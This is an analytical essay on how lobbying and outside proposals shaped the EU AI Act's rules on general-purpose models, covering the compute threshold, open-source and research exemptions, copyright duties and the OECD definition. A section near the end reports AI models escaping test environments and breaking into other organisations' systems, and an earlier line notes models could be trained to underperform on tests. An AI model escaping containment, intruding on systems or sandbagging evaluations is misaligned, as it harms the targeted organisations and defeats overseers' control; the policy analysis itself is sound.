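The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and most must also document their models. These duties apply whether or not the developer signs a code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory and two partner groups therefore went too far when they said in March 2024 that general-purpose AI had been "largely exempted" from the Act. Wang also goes too far in describing the law as merely encouraging developers of most general-purpose models to regulate themselves.

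Campaigners lost a great deal compared with Parliament's text. Models below the top tier no longer have to undergo evaluation, and Article 53 does not require their developers to reduce risks to health, fundamental rights or democracy. The law is still stricter than the Council's general approach of a year earlier, because the Act itself sets out the duties and the old opt-out is gone. The three governments' paper would have been a defeat for regulation, but it did not become law.

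Both start-ups were content with the result. Mensch told Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Andrulis called the current version "fine" and said that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". He did not name the improvements, but given the timing, moving evaluation to the top tier could have been one of them. The companies' satisfaction is weak evidence that they influenced the text, since they may also have been pleased that the law was milder than they feared.

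In 2025 Andrulis told Sifted that "plenty of small things" in the Act could be better. Mensch told the French inquiry in May 2026 that Mistral employed five people on compliance with all digital rules, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He found this bearable for a company of 1,000 but thought it would frighten off new founders. He also said that American companies win when new rules appear because they have far more lobbyists in Brussels, though Mistral's own record in 2023 is a good counterexample.

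### Mistral's deal with Microsoft

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and would distribute Mistral's models on its servers. Mistral had spent months telling politicians that strict rules would harm Europe's independence from American technology, and some of them felt misled. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the negotiations had noticed big technology companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them.

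Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later said the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". In *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2024) concludes that the two companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied for looser rules. This overlap makes coordination possible, and politicians had good reason to want to know about the talks at the time.

Microsoft and Mistral wanted different laws. In October 2023 Microsoft was asking governments for rules on only the most capable models, which would have covered its partner OpenAI and spared smaller rivals. Cédric O, lobbying for Mistral, opposed regulating models by their power at all. Microsoft may have lobbied less in November because the tiered approach under discussion was close to what it had requested.

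## How the computing threshold for the strictest tier was set

The AI Act mainly uses a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) to decide which models are capable enough for its strictest tier. Ten days before the political agreement, the Council's draft had set the threshold at 10^26, ten times higher. AI safety researchers had argued for a computing threshold in 2023. There is a fairly good case that they influenced the decision to use one, but only a weak case that they influenced the number.

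### Why count computing

A model with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and more training data takes more computing to train and usually performs better. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an analysis of 231 language models in which larger training runs led to better predictions of text. It adds that the amount of computing used in training predicts average performance across many tasks, but does not reliably predict performance on any single one. This is a weakness of a computing threshold, because a regulator may worry most about a single ability, such as helping someone build a weapon.

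The practical advantages of a compute threshold are easier to defend. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) argues that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts and outsiders can check it afterwards. Large training runs also cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. The paper recommends that regulators use the threshold to decide which models need closer scrutiny, since it does not measure how harmful a model is.

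Testing a model's abilities directly would be more accurate than using a computing threshold, but a regulator can do that only once the model exists. In late 2023, Bas, who worked for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, pointed out in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI* that developers could also train a model to underperform on chosen tests.

### How the idea reached the negotiators

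Kutterer writes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the "Center for AI Governance" first suggested regulating capable models by their compute. Kutterer cites a 2022 paper on compute trends, which measured how fast training runs had grown. The paper gave regulators a way to compare models but did not propose a legal threshold.

In May 2023, OpenAI publicly suggested a threshold based on capability or on "resources like compute", and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be "the best option on offer today", according to Pistillo and colleagues. Parliament's position of June 2023 already contained a version of the idea. It required the planned AI Office to issue guidelines on when training a foundation model counts as a "large training run", but no duties depended on that classification.

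"Frontier AI Regulation" appeared in July. Its lead author, Markus Anderljung, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. His co-authors included academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written the Cambridge group's submission to the Commission in 2021. They wanted safety standards for models that might have dangerous capabilities, which meant identifying those models in advance. "One simple approach", they wrote, would be to assume that any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP, might be dangerous enough to need the standards.

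Three months later the Spanish presidency proposed three tiers in a report for the trilogue of 24 October. European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) describes them:

- all foundation models, with some transparency duties
- "very capable foundation models", which the presidency wanted to define by FLOP
- widely used general-purpose systems, which it wanted to define by their number of registered users.

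The Forum, an association of AI companies, wrote its statement jointly with Aleph Alpha and two other firms. They accepted tiers but rejected the FLOP definition, wrongly claiming that "there is no correlation" between a given number of operations and a model's capabilities. Their warning that a fixed number would need constant updating and would be easy to get around was better founded.

Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) contains a more careful objection. Google accepted that bigger models tend to be more capable if the design, training method and data stay the same, but said that in practice all of these keep changing. It also gave the example of two models with the same training compute, only one of which had gone through careful data checks and safety testing. Google wanted performance tests instead, which it compared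 to crash tests for cars, with voluntary codes to settle the details. But the threshold was meant to choose which models to test, and a regulator still needs some way to do that.

Both objections failed, since FLOP stayed in every later version of the tier.

### The American definition in the European draft

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that imposed reporting requirements on developers of models trained using more than 10^26 operations. The Council's draft included the same number four weeks later.

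The draft defines a floating-point operation in exactly the same words as the American executive order, down to the "integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base", which makes a coincidence very unlikely. This is the closest the record of the AI Act comes to proof of copying. Somebody working on the European text had copied the definition from the order, and probably took the threshold from it too.

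Compute had already entered the EU talks as a measure through the Spanish report, which came out before the order. "Frontier AI Regulation" may have influenced the American number, and through it the Council's. But the paper's use of 10^26 in July is not good evidence that EU officials took the figure from the paper, since they also had a government document with the same figure.

### What each line catches

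For most large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Position |
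|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Below both lines |
| A 70-billion-parameter model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Below both lines |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |

With 15 trillion tokens, a developer crosses 10^25 at about 111 billion parameters and 10^26 at about 1.1 trillion. The shortcut is accurate enough for most purposes. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, Erben and colleagues show that it differs by about 6% from a more detailed calculation, which gives 4.06 × 10^25.

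For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters should count in the formula. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula then gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would give about 6 × 10^25, well above it.

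A regulator who does not know a model's design can estimate its training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed achieved. In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used this method in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* to estimate the cost of reaching the thresholds. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed and costing $2 an hour. Reaching 10^25 would take about 3.5 million chip-hours and cost $7 million, or about $10 million after allowing for failed runs. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $104 million.

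### From 10^26 to 10^25

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations. The lowest would have been a strange choice, because GPT-3, already three years old, had taken about 300 times as many to train. Bas proposed starting at 10^24, which would have covered about ten models from seven organisations.

The Council of the European Union's draft of 28 November set the threshold at 10^26. By 7 December, a compromise document seen by Euractiv had lowered it to 10^25, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The known drafts and press accounts do not identify who proposed the change.

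The most likely reason for choosing 10^25 is that it covered GPT-4. Bas's table, which uses figures from the research group Epoch, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 and its nearest rival, Google's PaLM 2, at 7.3 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded every model in the table. This would have been awkward because the draft defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and GPT-4 was the obvious example. At 10^25, the rule applied to GPT-4 and few other models. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker could name only GPT-4 and perhaps Gemini as models above the threshold. His *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) called the threshold too high and argued for 10^24. Erben and colleagues also think the lawmakers probably chose 10^25 to cover the most advanced models of the time.

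Parliament is the most plausible source of the lower threshold. In early November its co-rapporteurs had drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for "high-impact" models, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that later that month Parliament's members suggested sorting models by criteria that officials could update. Parliament wanted strict duties to cover more models, and a lower threshold achieved this.

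The Commission is the other possible source of the threshold. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* describes the provisional deal on foundation models as close to the Commission's compromise proposal, but after the final agreement Agence Europe wrote that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The two accounts could each be true of different parts of the deal.

### Was the lower number part of a trade?

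Parliament might have obtained the lower threshold by accepting lighter duties for all models outside the strictest tier. The duty to evaluate models was narrowed to the strictest tier over the same period, which is consistent with such a trade but doesn't prove it. Nobody involved is on record as describing one.

A trade also implies that each side gave up something it cared about, and it is hard to see what France, Germany and Italy lost when the threshold changed. No European company had a model above 10^25. A government that wanted to protect Mistral could welcome both changes, since one affected mainly American models and the other spared smaller developers an evaluation duty. In October, negotiators had already backed a plan to constrain the biggest systems without overburdening start-ups, Gulf News reported. The Commission's compromise of 19 November also kept the tiers while weakening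 the rules overall, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). Negotiators were therefore discussing lighter treatment of ordinary models before the Council's threshold changed.

The two changes were probably part of one package, but they more likely came from a shared wish to cover GPT-4 and leave out Mistral than from a trade of one change for the other. If that was the aim, it may not have worked for long, because by March 2024 Clark was guessing that Mistral's newest model had already crossed the threshold.

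### The 10,000 business users

The Council's draft of 28 November had a second automatic criterion for the top tier. A model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union counted as having a significant impact on the EU market, which placed it in the tier whatever its training compute.

The figure of 10,000 business users came from EU competition policy. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 law on dominant online platforms, uses it as part of its test for identifying "gatekeepers". Kutterer notes that the right to contest a classification resembles a procedure in the same law. The tier had a precedent in the Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on very large platforms. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, had proposed something similar for AI, arguing that larger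 developers can better afford compliance and that a small firm with few customers will usually do less damage.

In the final law, having 10,000 users no longer puts a model in the tier automatically. The number of users is one of the criteria in Annex XIII that the Commission must consider when it classifies a model by its own decision. The others include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the types of input and output.

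Google had asked for something close to this. It objected that user numbers fluctuate, become known only after release and are a poor measure of danger, since a few users in a critical sector could do more harm than millions doing trivial tasks. Bas, on the opposite side of the debate, also objected that user numbers are known only after release, so the similarity between Google's request and the change is weak evidence that Google caused it.

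The change may help explain the new compute threshold. Under the November draft, GPT-4 would probably have entered the tier because of its business users, even with the threshold at 10^26. Once models could no longer enter that way, negotiators who wanted GPT-4 in the tier by default needed a lower threshold.

### Who may change the number

The November draft let the Commission update the thresholds through implementing acts, on which a committee of national officials votes. The final law gave Parliament a veto by using delegated acts instead, which the Commission adopts itself but which take effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

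According to the Council's own papers, the presidency told the ambassadors that it would insist on implementing acts but would have to consider "some concessions to the EP" to reach a deal. It asked them in which cases they could accept delegated acts. The dispute was about power between the institutions, and outsiders had little to do with it. Bas, for example, had recommended implementing acts and no fixed number in the law, but neither recommendation was adopted.

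### Method and number

Safety researchers made the most developed public case for regulating by compute, and some of them had produced the estimates that let officials compare models. Without that work, negotiators might have defined the top tier by number of users or test scores, which were both under discussion.

The idea of using computing as a criterion also had other sources. OpenAI and Microsoft had endorsed it before "Frontier AI Regulation" appeared, and employees of both companies helped to write that paper. Bruegel's economists found hints of a compute criterion in work by Stanford researchers and by Kai Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser. Even without the researchers behind the paper, the American order would have given the Council a ready-made compute threshold in late October. Those researchers probably made the EU more likely to adopt a compute criterion, and to do so sooner, but it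 might well have adopted one without them.

The evidence that outside proposals influenced the number itself is much weaker. The paper's example was 10^26 floating-point operations and Bas wanted 10^24, but the law sets the threshold at 10^25. The negotiators seem to have picked that figure in December 2023 based on GPT-4's training compute.

### Pressure to raise the line

The threshold was chosen to cover one model, but it was bound to cover more. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. By 2025, some researchers who had developed compute estimates were recommending a higher threshold. Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla, who co-wrote the 2022 trends paper, helped write the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study does not represent the Commission's position.

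They recommended a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. At 10^25, they argued, the tier would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and officials would lack the staff to assess them all. Their forecasts for the number of models above the line between August 2025 and August 2026 had uncertainty ranges from 25 to 2,007. They wanted the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models and to be reviewed twice a year.

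Even a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations would soon be outdated, because training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or about tenfold every 18 months. One proposed option was to keep the threshold a fixed distance below the largest known training run.

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Whether to raise or lower it depends on what the tier is for. If officials want to watch the leading models, the threshold should rise as those models use more computing, but if they want to watch every model that could help someone build a weapon, it should fall as such models need less computing to train. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first purpose, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones.

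Industry also wanted the threshold raised. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to raise it to 10^26, ideally before the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and to add an alternative test based on capabilities. In April 2026, tens of models were about to cross the threshold, which had not changed since 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

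Simply raising the threshold is risky because training is becoming more efficient. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek's models as a recent example of strong capabilities achieved with less computing, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that such gains could make FLOP thresholds unsustainable.

If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 operations, a highly capable model trained with fewer would no longer enter the tier by default. The Commission could still classify such models under Annex XIII, but it would have to justify each classification.

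## Open-source and research exemptions and the copyright duties

The 10^25 threshold also affects developers who release general-purpose models under an open licence, because they are exempt from some of the Act's duties only if the model stays out of the systemic risk tier. Negotiators settled this exemption in the last ten days before the December 2023 agreement. Around the same time, they added an exclusion for research before release and widened Parliament's copyright duty. Outsiders had asked for something like each of these clauses.

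### The open-source exemption

The developer of an open-source model publishes its weights (the trained parameters) under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Parliament's June 2023 position exempted many open-source AI components but not foundation models, so Article 28b would have applied to a volunteer research group as well as to OpenAI.

On 26 July 2023 six organisations published a joint paper about this. They were Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face, LAION, Open Future and EleutherAI, which began as a grassroots effort to build a public language model. Open Future presented the paper as input for the trilogue. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* contains five requests:

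- define AI components clearly
- confirm that developers do not come under the Act by building open-source components together and sharing them in public repositories
- have the AI Office work with the open-source community
- make the research exception workable, with limited testing in real-world conditions
- set proportionate requirements for foundation models, and treat open-source ones separately.

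The six argued that openness already lets outsiders check a model. Their best example was Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into glamorised portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose training dataset is public, so a reporter could find specific pictures in the dataset that made such images more likely. Some of the duties Parliament proposed were also hard for small groups to meet. EleutherAI said it could not disclose all the required energy data because its cloud providers treated some of it as proprietary. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might regulate upstream projects "as if they are commercial products".

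The case against an exemption is that a developer loses control of a model once others can download it. An expert quoted in Morrison's *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (2023) considered open source incompatible with safe deployment because nobody can easily take responsibility for misuse. People working on catastrophic risks had hoped that at least the most important duties would also apply to open models.

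Hacker went further and recommended banning the open release of models at around 10^23 FLOP, because of the risk of malware and of biological and chemical terrorism. He wrote that users can easily strip the safety layers from a downloaded model. Training GPT-3 took more than 10^23 FLOP, and training the openly released DeepSeek-V3 later took about 30 times that figure, so his ban would have changed the field a great deal.

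The draft articles of 28 November contained no open-source exemption. But the Spanish presidency asked governments in its covering note whether they "could accept an exemption" for open-source models without systemic risk and open-source systems that were not high-risk (Council of the European Union). In the same paragraph, it asked whether they would let the codes of practice cover energy consumption. Parliament's text already dealt with both subjects, so the presidency was probably checking what it could concede to Parliament.

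The final exemption for models is narrower than the one the presidency asked about, which would have covered the Act's requirements in general. Under Article 53, an open-source developer does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. If the model is placed in the systemic risk tier, the developer loses the exemption and must also meet that tier's duties. A separate clause exempts open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules.

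A model counts as open only if its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer also must not make money from the model, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law firm's guide to the Commission's guidance. BCLP adds that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, though the Commission accepts some safety-related licence terms.

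The joint paper came four months before the presidency's question, so it passes a hoop test. The exemption most closely matches the paper's fifth request, which was for separate treatment of open-source foundation models. But Mistral and Meta also released open models and had more political weight than the six signatories. The exemption also has an obvious rationale that lawmakers could have reached without lobbying. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains that open models are transparent by nature, so general transparency rules matter less for them. The joint paper probably helped, mainly by showing members of Parliament that their exemption for components had left out the models people cared about.

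Hugging Face's 2025 guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, describes the outcome as "good news for the open-source community". That is true for developers below the top tier, because the Act's main duties for ordinary models concern documentation and copyright, and the exemption removes the documentation duties but not the copyright duties.

### The research exclusion

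During the trilogue, Microsoft and the six open-source organisations asked for more freedom to work on models before release. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Microsoft wanted to exempt foundation models "that are not placed on the market". The open-source organisations wanted a better research exception.

Neither request can be the origin of the research exclusion, because the Council and Parliament both had a research exception before the trilogue. The open-source paper already discusses the Council's approach to research and Article 2(5d) of Parliament's text. Such an exception is unsurprising in a law modelled on product safety, which lets a toy manufacturer build and test as many prototypes as it likes.

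The open-source groups wanted to extend the exception to limited testing in real-world conditions, but the final Act did not do so. The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not real-world testing, for which the Act sets separate conditions.

Negotiators also added an exclusion to the definition of a general-purpose AI model. The draft of 28 November said that research, development and prototyping "preceding the release on the market are not covered". CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the final Article 3 excludes models used for those activities before they reach the market, so the exclusion now applies to the model rather than the activity. On a literal reading, an unreleased research model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, and its developer owes none of the duties attached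 to such models.

Under Recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act "should not undermine research and development activity". Almost nobody objected at the time. Hacker, who thought the deal was too weak on most points about models, called the research exemption "laudable", but he worried that it was unclear whether academics who publish their models in public repositories would still count as researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) similarly argues that the Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

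### When an agent escapes a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, one of the six signatories of 2023. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

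The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information. The Commission's requests to leading developers cover security, including whether their models run in environments they cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

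By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

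The Commission has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. In September it told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties on systemic risk apply across a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its large pre-training run. In October an unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission "won't enforce in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The first answer means a developer could break the law through poor containment even if no model escaped, but according to the second, the Commission has to wait for an escape before it can enforce the Act.

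The lifecycle argument has some support in the Act. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and the word "development", which was added after the November draft, is one of the Commission's better arguments. But the article applies only to general-purpose AI models, and the definition of those models excludes research models that have not reached the market. A defence lawyer could argue that "development" refers only to the earlier development of a model that the company later sells.

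Whether the exclusion in the definition applies therefore depends largely on which model escaped. It does not help a company that was testing a model already on sale in the EU. The Hugging Face case is harder because an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). The paper argues that the Act may still cover models a company never releases.

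The Act can be read to cover some models that a company uses only internally. Weil explains that Recital 97 generally excludes such models unless they are essential for providing a product or service or they affect people's rights. A model that writes code for a commercial product might fall under that exception. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings of Article 2 under which the Act applies to internally deployed models. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model available only within the company that developed it. That definition covers a model in daily use inside a laboratory, but probably not one that has only been run in tests.

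The exception for real-world testing is a poor fit for an escape, because the Act uses the term for planned trials outside a laboratory and an escape is unplanned.

Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs. His view is evidence of what Parliament intended, though he has reason to defend a law he helped negotiate. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus and says that using the powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions".

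Incident reporting has a similar gap. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but developers may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told the AI Office about that breach, but the Commission has acknowledged that the company failed to file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with the software repository RubyGems.

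Scannell says the law "never envisaged" agents escaping from tests, and the requests made in 2023 support his claim. Those who wanted the exclusion were concerned about compliance work for researchers. Safety organisations were defending the duties on released models, and their best-known proposals for the trilogue did not include containment during testing.

### Copyright and training data

A 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them, and this covers much of the copying involved in training AI. Under Article 4(3), rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, for example in a machine-readable notice on a website. But an author who opts out cannot easily find out whether a developer complied.

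The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no duties connected to intellectual property. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (Veale and Quintais, 2026) notes that lawmakers added them during the negotiations, along with the other rules on general-purpose models. On 19 April 2023, 42 German associations and unions of authors and performers complained that developers were using protected works without permission or transparency, and called for stricter rules on generative AI. Parliament's position of June 2023 then required developers of generative models to publish a summary of their use of copyrighted training data.

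Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the requirement during the trilogue. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Microsoft calling it "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google calling it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Meta said the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright". All three faced copyright lawsuits, and a detailed list of training data could have helped the people suing them.

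The companies lost, and the duty grew:

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Draft of 28 November 2023 | Final Article 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Generative foundation models | All general-purpose models | All general-purpose models |
| Summary covers | Training data protected by copyright | All training content | All training content |
| Format | Developer's choice | AI Office template | AI Office template |
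| Opt-outs | No specific duty | Policy to "identify and respect" them | Policy to "identify and comply with" them |
| Technology for finding opt-outs | Not mentioned | State of the art "where applicable" | State of the art |

Covering all training content made the rule wider but also easier to follow, because Parliament's wording would have required developers to work out which of billions of web pages were in copyright. The November draft also added the duty on opt-outs, which tied the Act to a right that rightholders already had.

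Authors, publishers and music companies had the most to gain from both duties, and the German letter shows that authors were asking for transparency before Parliament voted. But the letter came five days after Parliament's negotiators had produced a draft on foundation models, so it is more likely to have strengthened support for a copyright clause than to have started Parliament's work on these models.

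One late change is more suggestive of outside influence. The November draft referred to "Union copyright law", while the final Act refers to copyright "and related rights". Related rights belong to performers, record producers and press publishers, among others, so music and press organisations would have wanted the addition. The evidence is still weak, because a legal drafter might have added the words for completeness.

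Hacker thought the copyright provisions reasonable but wanted lawmakers to clarify that the summary need not list individual works, which would be "prohibitively expensive". The Commission's July 2025 template takes that approach, asking developers to name the main datasets they used and describe other sources in general terms. For scraped web content, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, while small and medium-sized firms can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist therefore usually cannot tell whether a developer used a particular book, although a newspaper may be able to find its website listed.

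The Commission therefore removed much of the practical value of the duty rightholders had won when it set the details. Some developers have not even published a summary. Soares reports that by September 2026 the Commission had asked them for more information, which Risto Uuk called "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act. The Code of Practice has a separate chapter on copyright.

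### Whether narrow requests did better

The results are some evidence that narrow requests do better than broad ones. Open-source developers asked for relief from many of the Act's requirements and got an exemption from two documentation duties. Authors complained about generative AI in general, and the duties that survived were to publish a summary of training content and to have a policy on copyright opt-outs. The final Act dropped Parliament's much broader duties to reduce risks to fundamental rights and democracy for ordinary models.

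Low cost could also explain these results. A copyright policy and a summary cost far less than testing a model for risks to democracy, and the open-source exemption cost governments nothing. Narrow requests tend to be cheap, so three clauses are not enough to tell whether narrowness or low cost mattered.

Supplying ready-made wording was clearly not enough to get the text changed. Microsoft and Google made a narrow request, to delete the copyright disclosure rule, and Meta sent governments replacement text for dozens of articles. The rule survived and became broader.

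The starting text seems to have mattered more. Parliament's position already contained the training summary and an exemption for open-source components, and both institutions' texts had a research exception. Supporters of these clauses only had to keep or extend them, while Google, Microsoft and Meta had to persuade Parliament to give up something it had just voted for.

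## How the OECD's wording became the Act's definition of AI

The Act's definition of an AI system takes much of its wording from the OECD. Article 3(1) is 51 words long, and 30 consecutive words match the definition that the OECD's member countries approved on 8 November 2023, a month before the political agreement on the Act. The definition is central because the Act's bans and high-risk duties don't apply to software that falls outside it.

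The match between the OECD's definition of AI and the Act's looks like the clearest textual match in the Act, rivalled only by the definition of a floating-point operation copied from the American executive order. But EU drafts had contained much of the wording before the OECD adopted it, and most EU governments belong to the OECD, so the match alone doesn't show who influenced whom.

### The definitions side by side

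The OECD first defined an AI system in 2019, as a "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". The Commission started from that text in 2021 but made three main changes. It replaced "machine-based system" with "software", a term that EU law on medical devices already used, added "content" to the outputs, and covered only software developed with a technique listed in Annex I. The annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches (such as expert systems, which apply rules collected from specialists), and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

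*The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) follows the definition through the later drafts. The final wording below is from *Definitions*, a page by the German network regulator, Bundesnetzagentur.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | OECD, November 2023 | Final Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | "Software" | "System" | "Machine-based system" | "Machine-based system" | "Machine-based system" |
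| Techniques | List in Annex I | Machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches | None | None | None |
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "A given set" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" | "Explicit or implicit" |
| Inference | No | "Infers how to achieve" objectives | No | "Infers" how to generate outputs | "Infers" how to generate outputs |
| Content as an output | Yes | Yes | Only in a recital | Yes | Yes |
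| Environments | Those the system interacts with | Those the system interacts with | "Physical or virtual" | "Physical or virtual" | "Physical or virtual" |
| Autonomy | Only in a recital | "Elements of autonomy" | "Varying levels" | Systems "vary" in it | "Varying levels" |
| Adaptiveness | No | No | No | Systems "vary" in it | System "may exhibit" it |

The negotiators seem to have kept the beginning of Parliament's text and attached the OECD's new wording to it. The Act still describes systems that "operate with varying levels" of autonomy, a phrase Parliament had taken from the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD dropped that phrase in 2023 because readers might think it described a single system whose autonomy changed over time.

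### Which way the wording travelled

Trincado Castán finds all but one of the OECD's main additions in earlier EU texts. The Commission's proposal included "content". The Slovenian presidency's text of November 2021, quoted in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, described a system that "infers how to achieve" its objectives. Parliament's negotiators used "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" in a draft dated 3 March 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *A Preview into the European Parliament’s Position on the EU’s AI Act*.

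That order of events suggests that the OECD borrowed from the EU, but Parliament may instead have taken its new phrases from OECD discussions that were still under way. *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, an unsigned article that appears to rewrite a Euractiv report, says members of Parliament knew the OECD was revising its definition and tried to anticipate the result.

The word "infers" may go back to the OECD's own expert group. The OECD left some of the group's material out of its 2019 definition, but a US law of 2020 used it. Under that law, AI systems use "machine- and human-based inputs" and "model inference". A year later, the Slovenian text described a system that receives "machine and/or human-based data and inputs" and then "infers". The wording is so similar that Slovenian officials probably drew on the expert group's work or on the US law. If so, the idea the OECD adopted in 2023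 had come from its own experts five years earlier.

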